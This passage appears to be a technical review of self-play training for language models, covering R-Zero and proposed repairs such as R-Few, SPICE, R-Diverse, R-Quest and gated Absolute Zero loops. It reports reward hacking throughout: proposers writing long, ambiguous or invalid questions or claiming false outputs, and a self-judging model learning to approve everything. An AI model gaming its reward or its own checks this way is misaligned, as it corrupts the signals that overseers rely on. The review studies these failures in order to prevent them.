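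The questions also seemed to become harder. Yu and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro supply the correct answers and found that an untrained Qwen3-8B got a growing share of the questions wrong. They attribute this mainly to the length of the questions, and describe the long questions as reward hacking, meaning that the proposer raised its reward without doing what the designers wanted. The reward does not directly depend on length, but a long, convoluted question could make the solver's answers disagree as much as a deep one could.

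This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is that length and difficulty rose together. Difficulty also rose under R-Few, the team's own method, which shows the proposer a few human-written examples, but length stayed stable. Difficulty can therefore increase without longer questions, although how much of R-Zero's increase came from length remains unknown. A direct test would be to shorten the long questions without changing the mathematics and check whether the solver still fails.

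### Rewards from a model acting as judge

Agreement between answers works only when the answers are short enough to compare. For open-ended requests, researchers often use a model as a judge instead, and training can then reward answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had a Llama model with 3 billion parameters write instructions as the proposer and follow them as the solver. A separate reward model scored the responses. The solver's reward was this score, and the proposer's was the negative of the average score. Both roles also had a KL penalty, which the researchers credit with preventing the proposer from writing meaningless strings.

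Even so, some runs degenerated into what Kuba and colleagues call "adversarial nonsense". Often, the solver answered most requests in Python, even when code clearly didn't help. The KL penalty in the picture-description game had a similar limit, because it kept the speaker's English fluent but did not keep it accurate.

To address this, Kuba and colleagues added a second reward, for quality. A frozen copy of the original model scores each exchange on seven criteria, including whether the instruction is clear and whether the response is useful. The proposer and the solver both receive this score, so the proposer no longer benefits every time the solver fails. Kuba and colleagues report that training could then continue more or less indefinitely.

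They compared the two versions by how often each one's responses beat those of the original Llama model. When self-play started from that model, the version with the quality reward won 40.6% of comparisons and the version without it won 40.1%. They also started from a model already trained on an existing set of instructions, which won 40.9% before self-play. Self-play raised that figure to 43.1% with the quality reward and lowered it to 40.0% without it. These runs used a more reliable reward model than the one that favoured Python, so they do not show how well the quality reward prevents that failure.

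A proposer can make a task difficult by making it unreasonable, as the generated instructions show. One instruction after 500 iterations was a question about how Montessori classrooms differ from traditional ones. Another, after 1,000 iterations, was a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres on the air in a single scuba tank. The solver wrote that this was "highly challenging, if not impossible" but still produced a design.

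The reward model in these experiments did not change during training. When a model judges itself, it can also raise its reward by becoming a more lenient judge. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters. The instructions came from a fixed dataset, so there was no proposer. Another model turned each instruction into a checklist of requirements, such as using exactly three bullet points, mentioning Paris and avoiding the word "travel". The 7-billion-parameter model wrote a response, and its reward was the share of requirements it judged the response to meet.

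A response that meets two of these three requirements should earn a reward of two-thirds. The model can raise this to 1 by learning to meet the third requirement or by learning to mark it as met even when it isn't. Both changes alter the same parameters and earn the same reward. Dash and colleagues found that the model learned to approve almost everything, a failure they call always-yes collapse. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that simple rules can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

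Dash and colleagues give two reasons for the collapse. The shared parameters allow training to make the judge more lenient, and the judge is also likely to be overconfident about the kinds of response that the same model tends to write. Another of their runs helps separate the two. It used a frozen copy of the starting model as judge, which had the same blind spots but could not become more lenient. This judge was too weak to help, but it did not cause a collapse, and the score after 200 steps was almost unchanged at 73.83%.

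To keep a self-judging model stable, the researchers trained it on examples with known verdicts and on its own recent responses. They also collected several verdicts on each requirement and penalised approvals of responses that had failed overall. The score then rose to 77.0% after 100 steps. With a much larger outside judge of 120 billion parameters, it reached 85.0% after 500 steps.

R-Zero's solver also judges its own answers, by majority vote. It cannot approve every answer, but it could reach perfect agreement by making the same mistake every time. Keeping the labels fixed while the solver trains in each round slows this down, as does filtering out questions on which the solver already agrees with itself. Neither step corrects a wrong majority label.

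### A result in the other direction

In another experiment, self-play made questions more varied. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter model a narrow topic and had it write questions as a proposer and answer them as a solver. For arithmetic and algebra, the majority answer served as the label, as in R-Zero. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. For programming, the proposer also wrote tests for the solver's code, and accuracy rose from 32% to 39.1%.

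In the arithmetic task, Chen and colleagues compared questions the model wrote one at a time during training with 6,400 it had written in advance. The questions written during training were visibly more spread out when plotted, and the solver learned more from them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty following an instruction to be diverse, and that the solver's results give it a more concrete target.

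This does not directly contradict the findings on R-Zero. Yu and colleagues compared later questions with earlier ones from the same run, whereas Chen and colleagues compared two ways of producing questions. A proposer could lose variety over time and still write a more varied set than the one prepared in advance. Chen and colleagues also had the model write the advance questions 16 at a time, so the difference in variety may come partly from writing questions one at a time rather than from training the proposer.

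The results without proposer updates also support this possibility. Accuracy was 93.4% on multiplication and 56.3% on linear equations, not far below the best settings. However, the proposer and solver share parameters, so training the solver would still have changed the questions somewhat.

The proposer's reward also differs from R-Zero's. It is 1 whenever some but not all of the solver's four answers agree. A question therefore earns 1 whether three answers agree or the four split evenly, while R-Zero's formula would give 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second. Once most questions earn the full reward, GRPO changes the proposer little. The proposer still has an incentive to write ambiguous questions, but a much weaker one.

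Narrow topics leave less room for ambiguity. A sum has a definite answer however long it is, whereas R-Zero's prompt allows questions on anything from number theory to statistics. Chen and colleagues also trained for only 100 steps and report the best test score from each run, so their figures would not show a decline after the peak.

Errors could still enter through the solver. Chen and colleagues show the arithmetic questions progressing from 563 + 247 − 189 to 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111 after 20 steps. In the sample response to the second question, the solver rounds 384 ÷ 104 down to 3 and answers 235, but the correct value is about 235.69. If most of its answers contained the same rounding error, the reward would have reinforced it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that without outside guidance, nothing corrects an error the solver makes consistently.

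### What model size might change

R-Zero's experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models of 2026. Its larger models declined later than its smaller ones, which gives some reason to expect better results at greater scale. A stronger solver might also notice that the seating question is ambiguous, or it might always choose the same reading, in which case its answers would agree and the question would earn no reward.

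However, R-Zero's reward always depends on the current solver's limits. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find new questions that the solver answers inconsistently, either by making the mathematics harder or by making the ambiguity less obvious. The label checks suggest that increasing model size alone does not solve the problem, at least among small models. By the fourth round, between 42% and 45% of labels were correct at all three sizes, although the largest model had almost seven times as many parameters as the smallest.

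Much larger models also start with a limited range of questions when they have no examples to work from. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 queries from each of several models and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. The estimate was 12.0 for DeepSeek-V4, 11.1 for GPT-5.5, and lower for Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2. A reference set of only 175 instructions scored 20.0, and generation that drew on this whole set reached 29.1. None of these models was trained as a proposer, so the figures indicate how varied the questions would be at the start of self-play but don't measure drift.

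The same paper tests repeated training on a model's own labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model improved from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and a 7-billion-parameter one from 45.3 to 50.6. The larger model gained more, but further rounds brought little or no improvement to either.

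## Attempts to keep R-Zero's questions varied and meaningful

Researchers have proposed at least six fixes for R-Zero or similar self-play loops, based on different ideas of what went wrong. Some supply human questions or documents, some discourage repetition, and one also teaches the solver to reject invalid questions. None of them adds a KL penalty, the standard remedy for drift, because R-Zero's training already included one.

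### The KL penalty that was already active

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) trained R-Zero for five rounds with a KL penalty of weight 0.01 on both the proposer and the solver. The proposer still settled on a narrow set of questions, mostly between the first and second rounds. Yu and colleagues, *R-Diverse* and *Questioning the Questions* list the same weight for both roles in their own training, as does *J-Zero* (2026), a related system that takes most of its settings from R-Zero. The R-Zero runs that drifted in these studies therefore probably all had this penalty.

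A weight of 0.01 makes the KL penalty weak. In the optimal policy under this penalty, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a question's relative probability by e^(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. If the original model wrote a well-posed question a thousand times as often as an ambiguous one, but the ambiguous one earned 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy would write the ambiguous one about 22 times as often as the well-posed one. This example illustrates the penalty's weakness but does not predict the result of real training, which makes only a few updates per round and uses GRPO, which rescales the rewards.

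Dineen and colleagues also tried a penalty a hundred times as strong on 0.2% of the proposer's tokens, those whose probability and advantage varied together most strongly. It raised an 8-billion-parameter solver's average score from 39.4 to 41.6 but lowered a 4-billion-parameter solver's from 38.3 to 37.0. The questions' length and other simple features hardly changed. These results don't show what a strong penalty on every token would do, but in the picture-description game such a penalty preserved grammar better than meaning.

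Some self-play systems do without the penalty. *Absolute Zero* (2025), in which a Python interpreter checks the answers, switches it off for both roles.

### R-Few: human examples

Yu and colleagues argue that a model trained without outside guidance reinforces its own biases, and that its questions cluster around familiar material because its knowledge is fixed. Their method, R-Few, uses human-written questions as an anchor. They sampled 1% or 5% (about 2,300 or 11,600) of the 232,000 questions in WebInstruct, a set collected from the web. Each time the proposer writes a question, its prompt includes zero to five of these as examples. The solver trains on human and generated questions of medium difficulty, with extra weight on the human ones.

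The paper says the proposer's reward includes an alignment term that favours questions close in meaning to the human ones, but the reward as printed contains only R-Zero's difficulty reward and repetition penalty. The examples in the prompt may therefore be the only thing that makes the proposer's questions more like the human ones.

The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, five in mathematics and four in general reasoning. General-Reasoner is a model trained on the full WebInstruct set, and SPICE is a method that draws its questions from documents.

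| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% of human data | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% of human data | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | 54.3 | 56.0 |

With the larger model, R-Few did slightly better than General-Reasoner using a twentieth of the human data. Its lead comes from AMC, a benchmark of competition problems, where it scored 72.3 to General-Reasoner's 64.8. The two models' average scores on the other eight benchmarks are level. With the smaller model, R-Few was 3.6 points behind General-Reasoner.

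Yu and colleagues also removed parts of the 5% version for the 8B model. When they left the proposer untrained, the mathematics average fell from 71.0 to 68.0, barely above R-Zero's 67.6, and general reasoning fell from 38.9 to 37.4. The scores were 69.1 and 37.9 without the short supervised stage that taught the proposer the required format, and 69.1 and 38.1 without the selection of medium-difficulty questions. The paper's text gives smaller losses for the untrained proposer, 1.9 and 1.0 points, but these match the table's figures for removing the supervised stage.

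None of these tests removed the human data, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from guiding the proposer and how much from training the solver on human questions. The variety of the generated questions did stay stable during training, unlike in R-Zero.

Human examples also gave the researchers some control over the questions' relevance. When the examples came from one subject, the solver tended to improve most in that subject, although mathematics examples helped more widely. But the solver's majority vote still determined the labels for the generated questions, and the reported measures of variety, length and difficulty do not show whether more of the questions were valid.

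### SPICE: answers from documents

*SPICE* (2025) aims to fix two weaknesses of self-play. The model can generate false claims, and the solver can learn little from the proposer's questions because both have the same information. In SPICE, the proposer writes a question based on a document and takes the answer from that document. The solver answers without access to the document, as VentureBeat's *Meta's SPICE framework lets AI systems teach themselves to reason* explains.

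Suppose a document gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened. The proposer can ask for the year and use 1932 as the label. The label is correct even if most of the solver's attempts agree on 1930, whereas R-Zero would reward the wrong answer.

The proposer still earns the most when the solver succeeds about half the time. Yu and colleagues give its reward for a valid question as

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

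where v is the variance of the solver's answers. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then v = p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. The reward is 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.67 at p = 0.8 and about 0.04 at p = 1.

In the table above, SPICE did better than R-Few with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. The comparison is rough because Yu and colleagues copied SPICE's scores from its own report but reran R-Zero themselves.

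A question written from a document may not make sense without it. "When did the bridge open?" has a definite answer for a proposer reading about one bridge, but not for a solver that does not know which bridge is meant. The proposer is not rewarded for invalid questions, but this discourages ambiguous ones only to the extent that the system recognises the missing context. Restricting answers to documents also does not control which facts the proposer asks about.

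### R-Diverse and OCNR: a memory of earlier questions

R-Diverse attributes R-Zero's decline to a "diversity illusion", in which questions look varied but train the same few skills, because the repetition penalty misses reused and reworded questions.

To measure reuse, the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share of R-Zero's questions it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%, even as R-Zero's own repetition penalty fell. These percentages may be too high, since the researchers instructed GPT-4o to count any shared core technique as duplication and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt, but this alone would not explain the rise.

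*Questioning the Questions* provides separate evidence of rewording. In a sample of 200 questions from R-Zero's fifth round, three types of task made up 59.5%. Because R-Zero groups questions by comparing their wording, it split the largest type into 22 groups, which weakens the penalty for repetition. For example, if 44 questions in a batch of 200 are versions of one exercise, each loses 0.22 when they form a single group but only 0.01 when they form 22 pairs.

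R-Diverse instead compares the methods needed to solve the questions. A separate code model writes a short Python program for each question, using neutral variable names and keeping the numbers apart from the calculation. Another model turns each program into a vector, and the system measures how similar the vectors are. For example, one question might be how many rabbits are on a farm, given the total heads and legs of its chickens and rabbits. Another might be how many cars are in a car park, given the total number of cars and motorcycles and the total number of wheels. Both become programs that solve two linear equations, so they count as similar despite their different wording.

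The system also keeps the vectors of questions that passed the difficulty filter in earlier rounds. A new question receives the penalty

½ × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

A new question with a similarity of 0.9 to its closest predecessor and an average similarity of 0.35 to all predecessors receives a penalty of ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25, half the maximum difficulty reward of 0.5 in this version. The first term discourages close copies, and the second discourages questions in areas the proposer has already covered heavily. Earlier questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data, which resembles the accumulation of data that limits model collapse.

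The table shows the average on seven mathematics benchmarks after each round.

| R-Diverse model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.18 | 54.18 | 54.70 | 55.40 | 55.95 | 56.46 |

In the same paper, the 4B model trained with R-Zero peaked at 49.1 in round 3 and fell to 42.9 by round 5. The 8B model fell from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1. Overall scores improved steadily under R-Diverse, but scores on individual benchmarks varied widely. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, the 4B model trained with R-Diverse scored 11.67, 2.19, 6.25, 16.04 and 11.04 in rounds 1 to 5.

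Removing either part of the method lowered the 4B model's final average, to 49.62 without the memory and to 50.50 without the comparison of skills. Removing only the review of earlier questions lowered it to 51.18.

R-Diverse does not check whether a question is valid, so it can count a question with no answer as a new skill. Its prompt instructs the code model to guess what a flawed question meant rather than complain about it. In one example in the prompt, the question asks for a velocity and gives a distance, a time and an irrelevant voltage, and the expected program divides the distance by the time.

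The paper includes such a question as an example of how R-Zero's questions become more difficult. The question defines a whole number n as "super-divisible" if φ(n), the count of numbers up to n that share no factor with n other than 1, leaves a prime remainder when divided by every divisor of n. It asks for the smallest such n that meets a further condition. But 1 divides every n, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so no number is super-divisible and the question has no answer.

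*OCNR*, another 2026 method, also attributes the decline to questions that the solver has seen before. It judges a question's novelty from the solver's internal representation of it, rather than from a program. A detector learns to recognise questions like those already used in training, and the proposer gets a higher reward for questions the detector does not recognise. *OCNR* reports that this prevented the decline and kept models improving over many more rounds. But unfamiliar questions are not necessarily valid, and the detector could classify a contradictory question as new simply because it is strange.

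### Vocabulary dropout: blocking random words

Dineen and colleagues attribute the narrowing of questions to language's lack of fixed rules. In a game such as Go, a player has to find a strong legal move to make a position difficult. A proposer can instead find a few templates that reliably confuse the solver, and a repetition penalty only reduces the reward for using them.

Vocabulary dropout makes it harder for the proposer to rely on the same words. For each batch, it randomly blocks 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, except those needed for formatting, by setting their probability to zero. This happens both during the proposer's training and when it generates questions for the solver. If a template depends on ten particular tokens and 25% are blocked, all ten are available in only about 6% of batches. The proposer can use substitutes, but which ones are available changes from batch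 to batch.

The table shows the solvers' average on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds, based on three runs of each version.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| R-Zero, no tokens blocked | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% blocked | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% blocked | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Blocking 25% of the tokens helped the larger model but hurt the smaller one. Dineen and colleagues suggest that larger models can more easily find other ways to express a question. Choosing the better setting for each model after seeing the scores makes the method look somewhat better than choosing one in advance would.

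The questions became more varied. By one estimate, the 8B proposer's questions over all five rounds contained 57.2 distinct types with 25% blocked and 42.2 without blocking. To test whether the questions themselves were better, the researchers kept only those from the last round whose answers GPT-5-mini reproduced, and trained a new 4B model on them. It scored 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with the ordinary R-Zero ones. Much of the difference came from AMC, which has only 40 problems, but the result suggests that the dropout questions were better for training, since the labels in both sets had passed the same check.

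Vocabulary dropout did not make the answers more reliable. In the last round of the 8B runs, GPT-4.1-mini judged 79% of the suitably difficult questions to be well posed with dropout and 91% without it. The share with a correct stated answer was 23% with dropout and 32% without. Dropout still produced about twice as many questions with correct stated answers, 325 against 163, because far more of its questions were suitably difficult. With the 4B model, the counts were almost equal, at 269 with dropout and 275 without.

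The proposer's stated answers mattered because the solver was rewarded for matching them, whereas R-Zero rewards the solver for matching its own majority answer. In one question, Sophie buys 126 seeds and plants 34 on one day and 58 on the next. The proposer gave the number left as 92, which leaves out the second day, while all ten solver attempts gave the correct answer, 34. The paper describes such questions as earning the highest reward, but under its printed formula, a question with unanimous answers earns the proposer nothing and does not enter the solver's training data.

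### R-Quest: a solver that rejects questions

*Questioning the Questions* addresses validity directly with a method called R-Quest. GPT-5.6-Sol first labelled questions from five rounds of R-Zero's training data. In the final set, 1,317 of 2,240 questions were invalid. Of these, 28.9% contained contradictions, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous, and 13.7% left out necessary information.

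Before self-play, the solver trains on 1,943 of the labelled questions. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or for rejecting an invalid question, and −0.5 for rejecting a valid one. During self-play, it examines each new question nine times. If it rejects the question more than half the time, the proposer receives a negative reward and the question is excluded from the solver's training data. Labelled questions also make up 10% of the solver's data in every round, so that it can still recognise invalid ones.

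A frozen copy of the base model also compares each question with eight others from the same batch. If it finds any of the same type, the proposer gets no reward. If a type makes up a fraction f of the batch, a question of that type has about a (1 − f)⁸ chance of passing, which is 43% when f is 10% and 6% when f is 30%. Rare types can therefore persist, while common ones rarely earn a reward.

Over ten rounds with Qwen3-4B, R-Quest raised the average mathematics score from 46.17 to 51.92, while R-Zero's score fell to 34.60. R-Quest's score collapsed in the later rounds without the validity test, but declined only mildly and stayed above the starting score without the repetition test. Validity therefore mattered more than avoiding repetition for lasting improvement in this experiment.

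From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid. GPT-5.6-Sol also supplied the original labels, so this figure partly measures how well the solver learned that model's standards. On held-out questions, the final solver rejected 86.4% of the invalid ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on valid and invalid questions, was 72.9%, so it accepted only about 59% of the valid ones. Voting over nine attempts may improve this, but the gate could still exclude many useful questions.

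Many labels were also still wrong. In the tenth round, the majority answer was correct for 54.69% of R-Quest's valid questions, compared with 2.06% of R-Zero's. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight reduced repetition further but lowered the mathematics score. The researchers suggest that the stricter test rejected harder versions of familiar exercises, which a solver may need to improve.

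### What the repairs hold fixed

All six repairs add something that the proposer's reward cannot change.

| Repair | Held fixed or added from outside | Label for a generated question |
|---|---|---|
| R-Few | Human questions and answers | Solver's majority answer |
| SPICE | A collection of documents | Answer from the document |
| R-Diverse | Two outside models and a record of earlier questions | Solver's majority answer |
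| OCNR | A record of questions already used | Solver's majority answer in the shared test below |
| Vocabulary dropout | Random limits on the available words | Proposer's stated answer |
| R-Quest | Labelled questions and a frozen base model | Solver's majority answer |

The human examples in R-Few pull the proposer towards known material, as a KL penalty does. R-Diverse and OCNR instead push it away from what it has already written, which suits a proposer meant to find new problems but does not distinguish a new skill from a new kind of mistake. Only SPICE and R-Quest explicitly require a readable question to be valid before rewarding it, and only SPICE takes its labels from outside the models.

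*Questioning the Questions* tested four of the methods on the same models and benchmarks. It reimplemented OCNR and R-Diverse from their published descriptions. The table shows the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks in the best of five rounds.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
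| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

With Qwen3-4B, R-Diverse led R-Zero by 0.72 points in this test but by 3.52 in its own paper. Differences between the two versions of the method may explain part of the gap. Both comparisons also use R-Zero's best round, so they leave out its later decline and understate the benefit of a method meant to prevent it.

The shared test does not include R-Few, SPICE or vocabulary dropout, and comparing scores from separate papers is unreliable. R-Diverse and *Questioning the Questions* use the same seven benchmarks but report averages of 42.58 and 46.17, respectively, for the untrained Qwen3-4B model. This 3.59-point difference is larger than the gap between R-Zero and any of the fixes in the shared test.

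## Self-play with an outside checker: code and theorem proving

R-Zero labeled problems by majority vote among the solver's answers, so a mistake the solver made often enough was labeled correct. Running a program or checking a formal proof verifies an answer independently of the model. This removes one cause of decline, but the proposer can still write problems that have no fixed answer, unless a filter excludes them, or valid problems from which the solver learns nothing useful.

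### Absolute Zero and its proposer

In *Absolute Zero*, one language model writes short Python programs and solves puzzles about them. Each puzzle hides the program, its input or its output. If the program doubles a number, the solver might have to predict the output for 4, find an input that gives 10, or write the program from a few pairs of inputs and outputs. Python supplies the true outputs and checks the answers. A program enters training only if it runs without error, avoids certain risky packages and gives the same output when run twice.

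The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

The formula gives the highest reward for problems the solver almost never gets right, although the researchers describe it as a reward for moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, the reward is 0.875 for a problem solved once and 0.5 for one solved four times.

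The loop started from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised for code improved from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the score rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although the self-play used only programs.

Much of this kind of improvement does not depend on training the proposer. The general version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with full training, and to 45.4 when only the solver earned rewards. Removing the earlier problems that the proposer is prompted to differ from had a larger effect, reducing the final score to 43.8. *CompassPlay* (2026) repeats the solver-only comparison with the code model. Rewarding the proposer added 1.9 points in coding but nothing in mathematics, where the single solver-only run scored 48.0 and full training scored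 47.7. In all these runs, both roles shared one set of parameters, so the proposer still changed as the solver learned.

Python's checks do not exclude trivial problems. In a side experiment, the *Absolute Zero* researchers asked the model to build new programs out of earlier ones, which should have made them steadily harder. The model often wrote a program that only ran an earlier one and returned its result. These problems were valid but no harder than the old ones, and the researchers dropped the idea. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes identity-like problems as a general tendency of this proposer, which is a stronger claim than the original paper makes.

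A valid program can also contain hints. Comments in the proposer's code sometimes explained what a function did, and some programs contained variables that gave away the answer. The researchers tried removing the comments and, separately, the variables to make practice harder, but performance fell in both cases. They suggest that the proposer can communicate with the solver only through the code, and that comments make some otherwise impossible problems solvable. The program therefore resembles a message in a language game. The researchers did not test whether another model could use the same hints, which would help show whether the proposer and solver had co-adapted.

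### Entropy with a frozen proposer

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) trained *Absolute Zero* models, whose entropy fell during training, as it usually does in reinforcement learning. Entropy stayed higher in a 3-billion-parameter model when they stopped all updates from the proposer's reward. They suggest that training both the proposer and the solver doubles the pressure on the shared parameters.

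This result is weak evidence about the variety of the problems, because entropy here measures average uncertainty about the next token. A proposer could vary its wording while writing the same kind of exercise every time. In the ordinary runs, entropy was always higher in the proposer's role than in the solver's, so the solver lost more of its randomness.

Chae and colleagues also replaced the proposer's reward with R-Zero's formula, which peaks when half the attempts succeed. The change hardly affected entropy and lowered final accuracy by 2%. Difficulty rose during ordinary training, as intended, but the trained models beat the original ones only when given few attempts per problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play had mostly made the models produce good answers more often, and there was no sign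 that it let them solve problems the original models could not.

### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Pu and colleagues asked which part of such a loop keeps it stable. They used the output-prediction task from the background section, with Qwen3-4B in both roles, and varied three things.

The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's success rate, which the program calculated against either the true output or the proposer's claimed output. The proposer can exploit the second version by claiming a false output. If it writes the string reverser with the input "abc" and claims that the output is "xyz", a solver that always answers "cba" fails every time, and the proposer earns the full reward. Finally, the gate was either strict, as in *Absolute Zero*, or off, in which case every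 proposal that the program could parse entered the training data.

The table shows accuracy on test problems from the Python task and from a second task in a much simpler language.

| Output used in proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Gate | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
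| Claimed | Self-consistency | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Claimed | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True | Self-consistency | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Claimed | Self-consistency | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every gated run learned, while every ungated run ended far below its starting accuracy. Two related skills, finding inputs and writing code, followed the same pattern. The researchers did not run the eighth combination, in which a gated solver learns from true outputs and the proposer from its own claims. All runs used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, the same as R-Zero's, but it did not prevent the ungated runs from losing accuracy.

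Solvers that learned from true outputs failed because many of the ungated problems had no fixed answer. For example, a Python function that turns a set of words into a list can return them in a different order on each run. If the recorded output is "dog, cat" and the solver answers "cat, dog", it gets no reward even though its answer is equally good. Pu and colleagues say that such problems filled the training data and made the reward uninformative. They do not explain why an uninformative reward should lower accuracy from 0.14 to almost zero instead of leaving it unchanged.

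### The self-consistency trap

Solvers with a self-consistency reward failed differently. Suppose the correct output is 12, but the solver answers 10 in ten of its 16 samples and 12 in the other six. Each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 samples that agree with it, so each wrong answer gets 0.625 and each right answer gets 0.375. GRPO converts these rewards to advantages of about 0.77 and −1.29, which makes the wrong answer more common. Once all 16 answers are 10, every advantage is zero and the solver stays with the wrong answer.

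Pu and colleagues measured the trap as the self-consistency reward minus true accuracy on the training problems. In both Python runs without the gate, this difference rose to about 1, its maximum, within roughly 200 steps, meaning that the solver's answers agreed with each other almost perfectly but were almost always wrong. With the gate, the difference stayed small.

A gate cannot rule out the example above, because a valid problem can still have a popular wrong answer. It presumably helps by removing the problems on which agreement is the least reliable sign of a correct answer. For instance, a program that crashes has no right output, but the solver can still learn to give the same response every time.

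Among the ungated Python runs with a self-consistency reward, the run whose proposer learned from true outputs collapsed sooner than the one whose proposer learned from its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They argue that a proposer trained on true outputs writes well-structured programs, and that the solver's answers on these programs converge quickly whether or not they are correct.

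This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs. The gate admits only clean programs, yet the same pairing of proposer and solver reached 0.67 with the gate in place. Clean problems alone therefore cannot speed up collapse, and the effect must also depend on the rest of the training data. In the simple language, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended with the higher score, 0.38 against 0.18. Pu and colleagues appear to have run each combination once, and a difference in speed between two runs is weak evidence for a general rule.

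### A gate that leaks

Pu and colleagues then varied the probability that a program would enter the training data despite failing the check. They did this in the loop where neither role's reward depends on true outputs.

| Leak | Result |
|---|---|
| 0% | Accuracy of 0.674 on the Python task; gap between reward and true accuracy of 0.16 in training |
| 5% | Accuracy of 0.668; gap of 0.44 |
| 20% | Accuracy of 0.651 |
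| 40% | Accuracy of 0.004; average over several tasks 0.329, compared with 0.313 before training |
| 70% | Average over several tasks 0.305, compared with 0.316 before training |

The training signal thus became unreliable long before test accuracy fell. Someone who watched only the test score would have had no warning at a 5% or 20% leak. The failure showed up even later in the broader average, which includes easier and less closely related problems. At a 40% leak, that average was still just above its starting value, but it had lost nearly all of the improvement achieved with a strict gate, where it reached 0.619.

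When the gate admits 5% of invalid problems, the share of bad problems in the training data can also be much higher than 5%. If 80 of 100 proposals are invalid, the gate admits the 20 valid ones and about four invalid ones, so one admitted problem in six is bad. The proposer and solver then train on these problems, which affects what the proposer writes next. Pu and colleagues cite this feedback as the reason their loop tolerated less noise than earlier theory predicts for a fixed set of problems.

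In a further run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy kept up with the strict run until step 400, but at step 450 it was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for the strict run. The same leak caused a much smaller loss when it was present from the start, and the two results are hard to reconcile without repeated runs. As with Seeded Iterated Learning, though, the safeguard was still needed after a stable period.

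The strict gate kept training stable, but late in training fewer than 1% of the proposer's proposals entered the data. Most learning happened in the first 160 steps. The solver then improved slowly on stored problems before it stopped improving. Letting in more bad programs did not help. Pu and colleagues attribute the shortage of accepted proposals to the proposer's limited ability to find new problems of suitable difficulty, and suggest adding outside problems from time to time.

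### Whether the gate matters more than the reward

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability under any reward they tested, and that no reward is enough without it. Their second task supports only the first conclusion.

The task uses a language of 15 operations on two whole numbers, x and y. For example, ADD(x, MUL(x, y)) gives 8 when x is 2 and y is 3. Every expression that has a value has exactly one, so set order and rounding cannot make the answer ambiguous. Without a gate, solvers that learned from true outputs scored 0.50 and 0.58, close to their starting score of 0.53, while solvers with the self-consistency reward fell to 0.38 and 0.18. In this language, whether an ungated run collapsed depended on the solver's reward.

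The researchers reply that the simple language already excludes ambiguous outputs, as the gate would. This is reasonable, but it changes the claim to say that a truth-based reward needs problems with fixed answers, which a gate is one way to provide. The reply also overlooks that a gate does more than exclude ambiguous outputs. Even in the simple language, the self-consistency runs collapsed without the gate but not with it. There, the gate rejected expressions with no value, such as those that divide by zero.

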